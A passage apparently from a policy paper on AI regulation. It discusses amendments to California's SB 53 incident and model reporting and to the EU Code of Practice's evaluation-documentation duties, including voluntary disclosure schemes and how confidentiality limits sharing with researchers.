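The changes to California's SB 53 (2025) require only facts because a US court might strike down compulsory forecasts. California could make the common questions voluntary and protect the answers with a safe harbour. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as they take part in good faith.

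Some improvements may not need an amendment. The Office of Emergency Services could plausibly add the model's identifier to California's incident form. SB 53 also encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their model reports, so if a few companies adopted the threshold fields first, other companies' omissions could become obvious.

In Europe, Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code that signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results, and give them to the AI Office on request. The office could already ask for them in the layout of Part D. Sharing them with researchers is harder, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the office. The last amendment in the table therefore relies on companies' consent, which they are more likely to give if their competitors give it on the same day.
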